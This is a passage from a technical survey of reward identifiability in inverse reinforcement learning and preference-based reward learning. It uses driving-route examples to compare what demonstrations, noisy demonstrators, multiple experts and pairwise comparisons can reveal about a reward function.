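In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the set of all rewards compatible with the feedback the feasible set. If the feedback is that a particular policy is optimal, this set contains every reward under which no other policy has a higher expected return. The driver in the four-route example always takes A, so the feasible set contains every reward that satisfies the three inequalities of the first section. With values listed in the order A, B, C, D, it includes (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and the true reward, (1, 1, 0, −5).

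This feasible set is not an equivalence class, because the reward doesn't determine what the driver does. An optimal driver under the true reward might take A, B or a mixture, so f has no single output. The theorem that Skalse and colleagues prove for optimal behaviour assumes that the learner sees more, either the full set of optimal policies or a "maximally supportive" policy, which takes every optimal action with positive probability.

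Given such data, a reward R₂ belongs to the same class as the true reward R₁ if some function Ψ over states satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under R₁. Ψ plays the part of the new value function. Skalse and colleagues call the changes that meet this condition optimality-preserving transformations. For the four routes, equality has to hold for A and B but not for C or D, so the class is

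r(A) = r(B), with r(C) and r(D) both lower

Demonstrations of every optimal route rule out the constant reward and the reward under which only A is good. They are consistent with the true reward, but also with a version that has C and D swapped. These demonstrations therefore identify which routes are best, but not how bad the others are.

The same theorem applies to the driver who only ever takes A. If the learner assumes that this policy is maximally supportive, equality holds only for A, so A must be strictly better than B, C and D. Under this model of the driver, assuming that undemonstrated behaviour is worse is the same as assuming that the demonstrator shows every optimal action. The trips don't support this assumption, which narrows the set of rewards and here excludes the true one because it is false.

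Skalse and colleagues say that their theorem describes the ambiguity of algorithms that observe an optimal policy, such as Ng and Russell's. This seems to understate the ambiguity when demonstrators have settled on one of several equally good methods. Their policies omit some optimal actions, so the demonstrations narrow the reward only to the larger feasible set, which includes the constant reward.

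### What a noisy driver reveals

Demonstrators who sometimes choose inferior options give away much more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider one who maximises the return plus λ times the entropy of the policy, the objective behind maximum-entropy IRL. The learner knows λ and the transition probabilities, and with unlimited data it also knows the exact probability π(a|s) of every action in every state. These probabilities have the Boltzmann form:

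π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

Here Q and V include the value of future entropy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / λ), summing over the actions

To recover the reward, take the logarithm of π and multiply by λ, which gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Then replace Q by its definition and rearrange:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The learner has the first term but never observes V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v over states can take V's place. If we define r by the formula with v in place of V, then r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Dividing by λ, exponentiating and summing over the actions gives exp(v(s)/λ), because the probabilities add up to one. So v satisfies the equation for V.

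It remains to rule out a different solution to that equation. Cao and colleagues look at the gap between the true V and v, state by state. They show that the smallest gap is at least γ times itself, which is impossible for a negative number when γ is below 1, and that the largest gap is at most γ times itself, which is impossible for a positive one. The gap is therefore zero everywhere, v is the value function for this r, and π is the optimal policy. The result is

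r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], with v arbitrary

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy gives only k − 1 independent probabilities per state, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one value of v for each state. For the driver with a home and a workplace, four rewards have to be inferred from two independent probabilities.

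Changing v amounts to potential shaping, so the equivalence class consists of the true reward and all its shaped versions. Setting v to zero everywhere gives one member of the class, the reward λ log π(a|s). Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly. It treats the demonstrator as caring only about the present action.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the class is the same for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, whose action probabilities come from the ordinary Q without the entropy bonus. They also let the reward depend on the next state. Only the average reward over possible next states affects a choice, so a learner can move reward between outcomes of an action as long as the average stays the same, and can assign any reward to an outcome that never occurs.

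In the four-route example, the journey ends after one choice, so there is no future value and the formula becomes r = λ log π + v, with a single unknown v. With λ equal to 1, the logarithms of the driver's probabilities are −0.86 for A and B, −1.86 for C and −6.86 for D. Setting v to 1.86 gives the true rewards of 1, 1, 0 and −5. The table shows which candidate rewards fit each kind of information.

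| Reward for A, B, C, D | A is optimal | A is strictly best | A and B are the only optimal routes | Exact probabilities, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, −5 (true) | fits | excluded | fits | fits |
| 4, 4, 3, −2 (true plus 3) | fits | excluded | fits | fits |
| 2, 2, 0, −10 (true doubled) | fits | excluded | fits | excluded |
| 1, 1, −5, 0 (C and D swapped) | fits | excluded | fits | excluded |
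| 1, 0, 0, 0 (only A is good) | fits | fits | excluded | excluded |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (constant) | fits | excluded | excluded | excluded |

The learner can use exact probabilities to rule out the doubled reward only if it knows λ, as it does here, because doubling both λ and the rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged.

This is the most favourable result for learning from demonstrations alone. Nobody labels D as bad, but the driver takes it by mistake about once in a thousand trips. The learner uses that frequency, in place of negative examples, to work out exactly how bad D is.

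### A hundred trips instead of infinitely many

A perfectly Boltzmann-rational driver takes D with probability of about 0.001, so a small dataset will usually omit it. The chance that 100 demonstrations contain no trip along D is about 90 per cent, and for 1,000 demonstrations it is still about 35 per cent. A designer who wanted a 95 per cent chance of seeing D at least once would need nearly 2,900 trips, and any trip along D would put the driver in danger.

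When D is missing, the formula takes the logarithm of zero, so any finite reward for D again comes from a penalty or a prior. A hundred trips without D are good evidence only that its probability is below about 3 per cent, which puts its reward at least 1.7 below C's, whereas the true gap is 5. If D happens to appear once and C sixteen times, the estimated gap is 2.8, which makes D look safer than it is.

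These inferences also depend on the learner assuming the right choice set. If the driver has never heard of B, the learner's estimates for A, C and D remain correct relative to each other, because leaving out B doesn't change the ratios between their probabilities. But the estimate for B falls without limit as the trips accumulate, since more data reduce sampling error but don't correct the assumed choice set. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that their theorems assume the data come from the process the learner models, while people are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational.

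### States that nobody visited

The results so far assume that the learner has the demonstrator's policy for every state. An offline learner has a fixed set of recordings, which show the policy only in the states that appear in them. A noisy demonstrator tries every action. Skalse and colleagues find that, with unlimited data from such a demonstrator, learning from recordings adds ambiguity only about the rewards of transitions that can't be reached from the starting states.

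An optimal demonstrator leaves much more open, because there may be many states that the driver could have reached but never did. Suppose D is a turning into a valley with roads of its own, γ is 0.5, and A is worth 1. The driver never turns off. The valley could still be worth 100, as long as the turning itself costs more than 49:

−49 + 0.5 × 100 = 1

The recordings limit the combined value of turning off into the valley and carrying on from there, but not the rewards inside the valley. Skalse and colleagues explain that the rewards for leaving the visited states may have to offset the rewards beyond them, so that leaving doesn't become optimal. A planner that starts in the valley gets no guidance from this limit and has no grounds for treating the valley as bad.

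An offline learner may have no data on where the untried actions lead. Cao and colleagues can estimate transition probabilities from the same recordings they use to estimate the policy, because their demonstrator takes every action in every state infinitely often. If the demonstrator always takes A, the recordings don't show where the other turns lead, so the feasible set depends on a map or a simulator as well as on the demonstrations.

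### Why the right optimal policy may not be enough

Someone who only wants a car to drive well could reply that the learned reward doesn't have to match the true one, because the car will do the right thing as long as the learned reward has the right optimal policy.

The reply is correct for a planner that stays in the same environment, as long as the learned reward doesn't also make bad policies optimal, as the constant reward does. "Only A is good" meets this condition. Skalse and colleagues conclude more generally that the ambiguity of most data sources is harmless if the aim is to compute an optimal policy and use it in the environment where the reward was learned.

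The shaped reward from the home-and-work example shows how the reply fails in other environments. This reward passes every test in the original environment. Suppose a bridge then closes, so that a driver who sets off for work has to turn round and ends the period at home, still 0.5 worse off for fuel and time. Under the true reward, the best plan from home is to stay there, for a return of 0. Setting off in every period gives −0.5 each time, for a return of −1. Under the shaped reward, setting off gives 0.5 each time, for a return of 1, and staying at home gives 0. A planner with the shaped reward would therefore drive to the closed bridge in every period.

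The fault arises because the shaped reward for setting off includes a credit of 1 for arriving at work. This credit made sense when driving always led there. But the reward is a fixed number for each state and action, so the credit remains even though the driver no longer arrives.

Letting the reward depend on the next state would remove the credit, since a driver who ends up at home would receive the potential of home. But it would also leave more of the reward undetermined. Before the bridge closed, nobody set off for work and ended the period at home, so the demonstrations place no limit on the reward for doing so. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any numbers assigned to the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the original behaviour exactly and has those numbers as its expected rewards in the new environment. The result requires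 rewards that can vary with the next state, and how much it matters in practice depends on how much of the environment changes.

Cao and colleagues connect the problem with the economist Robert Lucas's criticism of policy forecasts. People change how they make decisions when policy changes, so a forecaster needs to know what they want as well as what they did. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Tobin tax, a tax on financial transactions, whose effects nobody can predict without knowing investors' preferences for trading.

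However, Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward in the feasible set. For example, if the learner has the exact probabilities with which a Boltzmann-rational driver chooses each route, it can predict the driver's choices after one route closes. The learner knows the routes' rewards up to an additive constant, which is the same for every route and so doesn't affect the choice among those still open.

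### Several drivers or several environments

If a change of environment exposes the differences between rewards, watching people in more than one environment should help to find the true one. In the four-route example, if A is closed, the optimal driver takes B, so B is at least as good as C and D. If B is closed as well, the driver takes C, so C is at least as good as D. The learner now has the full order, though nobody has labelled any route as bad. It still doesn't know that A and B tie, or that D is dangerous rather than just slightly worse than C.

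The gain is larger with noisy demonstrators. Cao and colleagues prove that two of them are enough to identify the reward up to an additive constant, if they share a reward and their environments or discount factors differ in the right way. Each demonstrator's policy gives a version of the formula with a different unknown function v. Both versions must yield the same r, so subtracting one from the other gives a system of linear equations in the two unknown functions. If these equations determine the functions up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant.

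In the home-and-work example, an observer could distinguish the true reward from the shaped one by also watching a more patient driver, with the same true reward but a γ of 0.9. The first driver, if Boltzmann-rational with β equal to 1, leaves home for work with probability 0.56 under both rewards. The more patient driver does so with probability 0.70 under the true reward and 0.51 under the shaped one, because the shaping potential was built for the first driver's discount factor of 0.5.

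Rolland and colleagues turned the requirement into a computable test. The test uses a matrix with one row of blocks for each action a, in which I − γ₁Tₐ¹ and I − γ₂Tₐ² are side by side. Here Tₐ¹ and Tₐ² are the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of independent columns, is one less than twice the number of states. If only the discount factor differs, it is enough that the stacked differences between the actions' transition matrices have rank one less than the number of states. In the home and work example, there are two states and the difference between the matrices for staying and driving has rank one, so two drivers with different patience are enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

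These conditions are hard to meet in practice. Both drivers must have the same reward, and the learner must know how patient each one is. Rolland and colleagues also warn that rank is very sensitive to small errors, which matters when the transition probabilities are estimates. And they prove that no number of experts is enough if the environment contains an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that changes over time unaffected by the agent's actions or the rest of the state. A driver who hates rain and one who doesn't mind it may drive identically everywhere, because neither can do anything about the rain. This ambiguity seems harmless unless someone becomes able to control the weather.

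A planner usually doesn't need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give conditions under which a reward compatible with the observed experts produces an optimal policy in a new environment, even though the experts' behaviour doesn't determine the reward.

### Assumptions about the form of the reward

Without a second driver, a learner can restrict the rewards it considers. Economists often assume that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, which supplies the one number per state that the formula lacks. Rawat and Rust describe an application to serialised fiction in which readers can always quit and get a payoff of zero, which seems a reasonable anchor.

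An unreasonable assumption can do damage without any sign of it in the data. Suppose an analyst of the home-and-work driver assumes that staying put is worth nothing in either place. This is true at home but false at work. The reward that satisfies the assumption and reproduces the driver's behaviour is the shaped reward in the table, which sends the car to the closed bridge. It fits the demonstrations as well as the true reward does, so collecting more of them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

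Another restriction is that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions under which this identifies the reward up to a constant from a single noisy demonstrator. The actions must lead to different places in enough ways, as they do in the home-and-work example. Unlike the anchor, this assumption can be shown to be false with good enough data. It implies that the driver favours work over home equally strongly from either starting point, since only the destination matters. The true driver, who incurs a penalty for every trip, favours work much more when already there, and no state-only reward reproduces that difference.

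Observing decisions at different times before a deadline can also help identify the reward. The last decision depends only on immediate rewards, because nothing follows it. The decision before it also depends on which state is better to end up in. If the reward stays the same throughout and the learner knows the value of each final state, comparing the two decisions separates present rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant when the agent can reach every state and has sufficiently varied paths. In the home and work example, two decisions are enough.

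In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) allow the reward to change over time. If it may change at every step, each step adds new unknowns, and the learner can infer almost nothing about the reward from the demonstrations. Their sparsity prior therefore selects a reward that explains the policy with as few changes as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the final time step, extending an interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. They prove that this greedy procedure finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time, although problems of this kind are generally hard.

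The rank prior of Shehab and colleagues selects a reward built from the fewest features, and the designer doesn't have to name those features in advance. Finding this reward exactly means minimising the rank of a matrix, and they solve an easier convex approximation instead. Both priors are versions of Occam's razor and may well be right for many tasks. But both assume a policy that gives every action a positive probability. They determine how the reward varies over time, but don't help determine the reward of an action that never appears in the recordings.

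### Choosing for the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli object to the usual practice of taking an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and then acting as if it were the true one. Nothing guarantees that the result will be good under the true reward, and the usual methods don't estimate how bad it might be. They propose to keep the whole set and choose the action, policy or other output x that does best in the worst case:

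choose x to minimise the largest loss L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set

The loss depends on what the feedback is used for. For planning, it is the best achievable return under r minus the return of the chosen policy. The smallest worst-case loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for that purpose.

For the four routes, let the feasible set contain every reward between 0 and 1 under which A is optimal. With all roads open, A minimizes the worst-case loss, since its loss is zero under every reward in the set. If A is closed, a planner that commits to one route could lose 1, because that route could be worth 0 and another worth 1. Choosing among B, C and D with equal probability minimizes the worst-case expected loss. That loss is two thirds, which occurs when one of the three routes is worth 1 and the others are worth 0.

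A planner that had never seen a trip would face the same two thirds. Once A is closed, the demonstrations don't help the planner choose, because A may have the maximum reward, and then the three inequalities don't restrict B, C or D. Assuming that A is strictly best wouldn't help either, since it gives no reason to prefer B to D.

The method also works with less trust in the demonstrator. If the driver may fall short of the optimum by up to t, the feasible set grows to include rewards under which another route beats A by up to t, and a planner that takes A loses at most t. When a learner must output a single reward function, the one with the smallest worst-case error may lie outside the feasible set, much as the centre of a crescent lies outside the crescent. The output would then be a reward function that the learner has already ruled out.

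The worst-case problem can be difficult to solve, and Lazzati and Metelli provide an algorithm for only one purpose, judging how much better one policy is than another. Their measure is useful even when the recommended choice is no better than a guess, because it shows in advance that the demonstrations can't support the intended use. They then advise collecting other feedback if possible, and otherwise accepting a weaker guarantee.

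## What theory says preference pairs add

When demonstrations don't support the intended use of a reward, a designer can collect preference pairs instead. The learner then doesn't have to guess what the alternatives were, because a person has compared both behaviours in each pair.

### From every trajectory to two

The standard model of such answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It follows from the Boltzmann formula when the choice set contains only two options. With β equal to 1, the probability that the judge prefers behaviour 1 to behaviour 2 is

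P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r₁) gives

P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The rewards enter only through their difference. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, differences are therefore all that pairwise data can identify.

The learner looks for the rewards that make the judge's answers most probable, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss:

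loss = − Σ [μ log P(1 ≻ 2) + (1 − μ) log P(2 ≻ 1)]

The sum runs over the comparisons. μ is 1 if the judge preferred behaviour 1 and 0 if they preferred behaviour 2. Knox and colleagues set it to a half if the judge had no preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

The log-likelihoods of a demonstration and a comparison have the same form:

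ζ demonstrated: r(ζ) − log Σ exp(r(ζ′)), over all trajectories ζ′

ζ preferred to ξ: r(ζ) − log [exp(r(ζ)) + exp(r(ξ))]

The second term again lowers the scores of the alternatives, but in a comparison the only alternative is ξ, which the judge saw and rejected.

When all four rewards start at zero, a demonstration of A lowers the rewards of B, C and D equally. A single judgement that A is better than C raises A's reward by 0.5, lowers C's by 0.5, and leaves B's and D's unchanged. C is still a negative example, but now a judge has compared it with A and found it worse. A judge comparing A with B will choose A about half the time, which lowers B's reward, and B the other half, which raises it.

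### Three questions about four routes

The table shows how a Boltzmann-rational judge would answer three questions about the routes.

| Comparison | True difference in reward | How often the judge picks the first route |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0 | 50% |
| A with C | 1 | 73.1% |
| C with D | 5 | 99.3% |

Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference gives r₁ − r₂ = log(P / (1 − P)), so with enough answers the learner recovers differences of 0, 1 and 5. If we set A's reward to 1, the others are 1, 0 and −5, which are the true rewards. B is no longer a false negative, and D is clearly dangerous. Nobody compared A with D, but adding the three differences gives 6.

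Unlimited demonstrations from a noisy driver gave the same four rewards in the previous section, but only because the driver took D about once in a thousand trips. A designer who can ask questions doesn't have to wait for those rare trips, and the judge may be able to assess D from a map or a simulation without anyone driving it.

With 100 answers to each question, the estimates for A, B and C are rough but usable. There is about an even chance that C wins all 100 of its comparisons with D. The best-fitting difference between their rewards is then infinite, and a penalty on large rewards is needed to keep the estimate finite. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the general condition that Bradley–Terry estimates are determined up to a constant if the comparison graph is strongly connected. This means that if we draw an arrow from the loser to the winner of each comparison, we can follow arrows from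 any option to any other. The condition fails if D never wins, because no arrow leads to D.

Even so, if C wins all 100 comparisons with D, that is good evidence that D wins less than 3 per cent of the time, which puts D at least 3.5 below C. A hundred trips that avoid D put it only 1.7 below C.

Comparisons can also test the designer's choice of features. The ten trips along A couldn't distinguish the design in which A and B share a feature from the one in which A and D do. The second design gives A and D the same score, so if it were right, the judge would pick each half the time. The judge picks A 99.8 per cent of the time, so a few questions about A and D are enough to reject that design, which would have sent the car along D.

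### Partial return and regret

Choosing a route is a single decision, so judges have only each route's reward to compare. In longer tasks, they usually see short clips of behaviour, called segments, and the learner needs a model of how judges compare these. Most methods assume that judges compare segments by partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within each segment.

Knox and colleagues consider this implausible. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return because the scrape has a cost and the crash comes after the segment ends. Most people would presumably prefer the second. This is why Knox and colleagues propose that judges compare regret instead. For a segment, regret is a sum over its steps:

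regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

V\*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the best after taking action a.

The two models can predict opposite preferences, as they do for the home-and-work driver. Staying at home has a reward of 0 and driving to work has a reward of −0.5, so a judge who uses partial return prefers driving only 38 per cent of the time. Driving is the optimal action and staying has a regret of 0.25, so a judge who uses regret prefers driving 56 per cent of the time. The two models agree when segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, as the four routes do.

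Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all segments of a given length always lead to a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. Since only optimal segments have zero regret, they rank above all others. Their actions are the optimal actions, and any reward that reproduces the preferences must make the same actions optimal. The proof holds whether or not the judge makes errors.

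The theorem does not guarantee that a learner will recover the true reward. Potential shaping leaves V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) unchanged, so a judge who uses regret would give the same answers under the true reward and the shaped reward from the previous section. A learner could still learn the shaped reward and send the car to the closed bridge. A judge who uses partial return would give different answers under the two rewards, preferring driving 38 per cent of the time under one and 62 per cent under the other.

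### Where partial return fails

Knox and colleagues prove that preferences based on partial return can still fail to identify even the optimal policies. In their first counterexample, a safe action has a reward of 0, and a risky action has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If the win is worth 11, the risky action is better, with an expected reward of 0.5. If the win is worth 9, the expected reward is −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, a judge who compares outcomes by partial return and never errs ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss third, so the learner can't determine from these preferences which action is better.

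In principle, a judge with Boltzmann errors would reveal the difference. Such a judge would prefer the safe outcome to a win of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and to a win of 11 about once in 60,000. Few projects could collect enough comparisons to measure such rare errors. Asking the judge to compare the gamble itself with the safe outcome would be easier, because the answer depends directly on whether the win exceeds 10.

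The same failure can occur without randomness. Suppose an agent can quit for a penalty of 5 or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if the penalty for each step is 1, but quitting is better if it is 3. A judge who sees one step at a time prefers a detour step to quitting in both cases.

Preferences can also fail to determine the best policy when a task can end at different times. Suppose each step towards a goal has a reward of -1, so that the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every reward makes it +1 per step, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal for as long as possible. When the judge compares segments of equal length, the added amounts cancel, so the preferences are the same under both rewards. The judge's errors don't help to distinguish the rewards, because the probability of each choice is also the same. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be partly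 why researchers often make every episode the same length, which makes an added constant harmless.

Segments of a single step also contain no information about the discount factor γ. With the home-and-work rewards, driving to work is optimal if γ is above one third, and staying at home is optimal below that. One-step comparisons by partial return are the same in both cases, so the designer has to supply γ.

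### Noisy answers, exact answers and lotteries

Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited comparisons cannot determine if judges do use the return. In the table, "fragments" are trajectory pieces of any length, and "complete trajectories" begin in a starting state and run to the end.

| What the judge compares | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with Boltzmann errors | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
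| Complete trajectories, with Boltzmann errors | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Fragments, without errors | At least the scale and rewards for impossible transitions; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |
| Complete trajectories, without errors | At least the same shaping, the scale and rewards for unreachable transitions |
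| Lotteries over complete trajectories, without errors | The same shaping, the scale and rewards for unreachable transitions |

The first, second and last rows are exact. For the other two, Skalse and colleagues prove only bounds.

The first row rules out an added constant, which seems to contradict Knox and colleagues. The results differ because Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of different lengths, including empty ones. An empty fragment has a return of zero, so comparing it with a single step reveals the absolute reward for that step. It is less clear how a person would compare a clip of driving with no clip at all.

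A judge who makes Boltzmann errors is also more informative than one who makes no errors. Without errors, C beats D every time, whether D is slightly worse or disastrous. With Boltzmann errors, the error rate falls as the difference grows, so it measures the difference. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. Suppose the judge instead picks the worse option 10 per cent of the time, however bad it is. A learner that assumes Boltzmann errors would estimate every difference as log 9, or about 2.2, and would put D only 2.2 below C. Comparing A and D directly could expose the mistake, because adding the estimated differences puts D 4.4 below A, but the direct comparison would again give 2.2.

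### When the model of the judge is wrong

Judges may also anticipate what happens after a segment, and their expectations may be wrong. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. The person therefore prefers a move to the left. A learner that uses the regret model assumes the person knows how the grid works, and concludes there must be a large reward on the left.

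Marklund and Van Roy propose a third model, in which judges compare the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = Σ r(s, a) + V(final state)

V is the future reward the judge expects, correctly or not. The learner estimates r and V separately, so the mistake about the grid ends up in V. The theorem assumes that some reward function expresses the judge's preferences over entire futures, and that the judge prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. It also assumes that the imagined long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts. Under these assumptions, if r and V reproduce all the judge's preferences between segments, r ranks entire futures correctly. The method also works if the judge ignores the future, in which case V is zero.

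The opposite mistake, assuming that judges don't anticipate the future when they do, can also be serious. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyze it in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. If the judges compare single steps from the same state, and these comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the judges' value function plus a constant. The learner therefore treats states that are useful for getting later reward as good in themselves.

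They then construct an environment with three states. The first gives no reward and is slow to leave, the second gives a reward of −1 per period, and the third gives a large reward and leads back to the first. An agent has to pass through the second state to reach the third, but it can also stay in the second. Judges value the second state because the third usually comes next. An agent that treats this value as reward stays in the second state forever and receives −1 every period, the worst possible average. The judges' comparisons were correct, and the error came from how the learner interpreted them.

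*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows how little comparisons identify if the model of the judge is flexible enough. Suppose the judge gives each pair an amount of attention β, which can't be negative, and has a default leaning d towards one of the options regardless of its merits. Let ℓ be the observed log(P / (1 − P)). Then any rewards v₁ and v₂ fit the data perfectly if

d = ℓ − β(v₁ − v₂)

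For example, a learner could assign C a value of −5 and D a value of 0. With β equal to 1, a leaning of 10 towards C would then explain why C wins 99.3 per cent of the time. Ruling out default leanings helps, but attention may still vary between pairs, so D could be only 0.1 worse than C, with a β of 50 for that pair. The even split between A and B could also mean that the judge wasn't paying attention. More answers of the same kind would not resolve this. A leaning of 10 is implausible, and it may be reasonable to exclude it, but doing so relies on an assumption about judges that does not come from the comparisons.

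Sometimes no set of scores fits the answers. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the method generally finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the true probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, its predictions were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the Bradley–Terry model was correct and by 6.6 when it wasn't, an error that more data can't fully remove.

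### Pairs that nobody judged

Pukdee and colleagues also prove a result about how the pairs come about. Suppose a dataset takes its winners from one source and its losers independently from another, with probabilities p₊ and p₋. The Bradley–Terry model then fits exactly, and the score of a behaviour y is

r(y) = log [p₊(y) / p₋(y)]

The logarithm of the ideal discriminator's odds in adversarial imitation gives the same result. If a designer uses the driver's trips as winners and randomly chosen routes as losers, B never appears among the winners, so its score falls without limit, as D's does. These data are formatted as preferences but still contain the assumption that undemonstrated behaviour is bad. Preference pairs avoid this assumption when somebody has looked at both routes.

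### Better than the alternative, but still bad

A preference pair shows which option is better, but not whether either is good. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a judge comparing two poor options can't report that one is better but both are bad. Suppose routes A and B are good, C and D are inferior, and C is better than D. A learner that starts with all scores at zero and asks only about C and D will score C at 2.5 and D at −2.5, while A and B stay at zero. A planner would then choose C over both good routes.

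Scores from different situations may not be comparable either. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that when judges compare a language model's answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. Similarly, if judges only compare driving routes with the same destination, the scores don't show whether the best route to the airport is better than the worst route to work.

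One remedy is to include an option of known value in the comparisons. If staying at home is worth 0, its comparisons with C split evenly, and its comparisons with D overwhelmingly favor home. A demonstration can also serve as the standard. If "good" means as good as A, any route that wins half its comparisons with A is good, and the learner can label B as positive.

Another remedy is to ask for ratings. White and colleagues show the judge one segment at a time and ask for a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Ratings imply preferences between segments in different classes, but Wirth and colleagues point out that one can't recover ratings from pairwise preferences. However, ratings don't record differences within a class. If the judge rates both C and D as "bad", the ratings don't show that one is mediocre and the other is dangerous.

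### Routes that nobody compared

If a route appears in no comparison and shares no features with routes that do, its reward never enters the loss, so training doesn't change it. The table shows the scores a learner reaches if it starts at zero and has one reward per route. The first row repeats the maximum-entropy result for ten trips, and the others assume many answers to each question and a negligible penalty. The last three columns give the average true reward of a planner that optimises the scores and breaks ties at random.

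| Data | A | B | C | D | All open | A closed | A and B closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten trips along A | 1.91 | −0.64 | −0.64 | −0.64 | 1 | −1.33 | −2.5 |
| C with D | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A with B, A with C | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| A with B, A with C, C with D | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 | −4.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, the learner has correctly found that A and B tie and that C is worse. D keeps its starting score of zero, which is now higher than C's, so a planner chooses D when A and B are closed. The demonstrations at least left C and D tied. Removing the assumption that unexamined behaviour is bad therefore doesn't make a learner cautious about such behaviour, so a designer who wants caution has to add it separately.

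It is rarely possible to ask about every trajectory. For the earlier task with twenty yes-or-no decisions, linking all the trajectories would take more than a million comparisons. Practical systems therefore rely on shared features, as they do with demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that comparisons identify only the feature weights, or combinations of them, that affect differences in reward. For instance, comparing A with B can't show the value of main roads, because both routes follow them.

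Pukdee and colleagues measure coverage with a quantity called connectivity. Roughly, it is high if two scoring functions that disagree about the behaviours of interest must also disagree about the pairs in the data. In their simulations, connectivity was low when the losers were almost always very bad or almost always nearly as good as possible, and accuracy was poor when connectivity was low. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a similar point about language models: if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the learner may pick up crude rules about format or refusals and miss subtle differences in truthfulness.

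Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instruction-following. The models trained on the two datasets that emphasise safety ranked 74 and 75 per cent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 78 per cent for a third dataset and 82 per cent for the one that matched the test. The two safety datasets had the lowest connectivity to the test pairs, which is consistent with the theory. However, another reward model supplied the test labels, and four datasets are too few to rule out other explanations.

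A few well-chosen questions can still help a lot when the learner also has demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli combine different kinds of feedback by keeping only the rewards that belong to every feasible set. With A closed and rewards between 0 and 1, the demonstrations alone left a worst-case expected loss of two thirds. If a judge who makes no errors reports that C is at least as good as D, the planner can ignore D and choose evenly between B and C, which reduces the loss to one half. If the judge also reports that B is at least as good as C, the planner can choose B with zero loss, even though the learner still doesn't know how dangerous D is.

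## Experiments that treat undemonstrated behaviour as unlabelled

Preference pairs replace assumptions about undemonstrated behaviour with judgements that people have to make. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning needs only the demonstrations and an unlabelled pool, such as the learner's own attempts or old recordings. Researchers have tested PU methods for learning rewards mainly on simulated robots, and the most detailed experiments date from 2019 and 2020.

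### Why a GAIL discriminator gets worse as the agent improves

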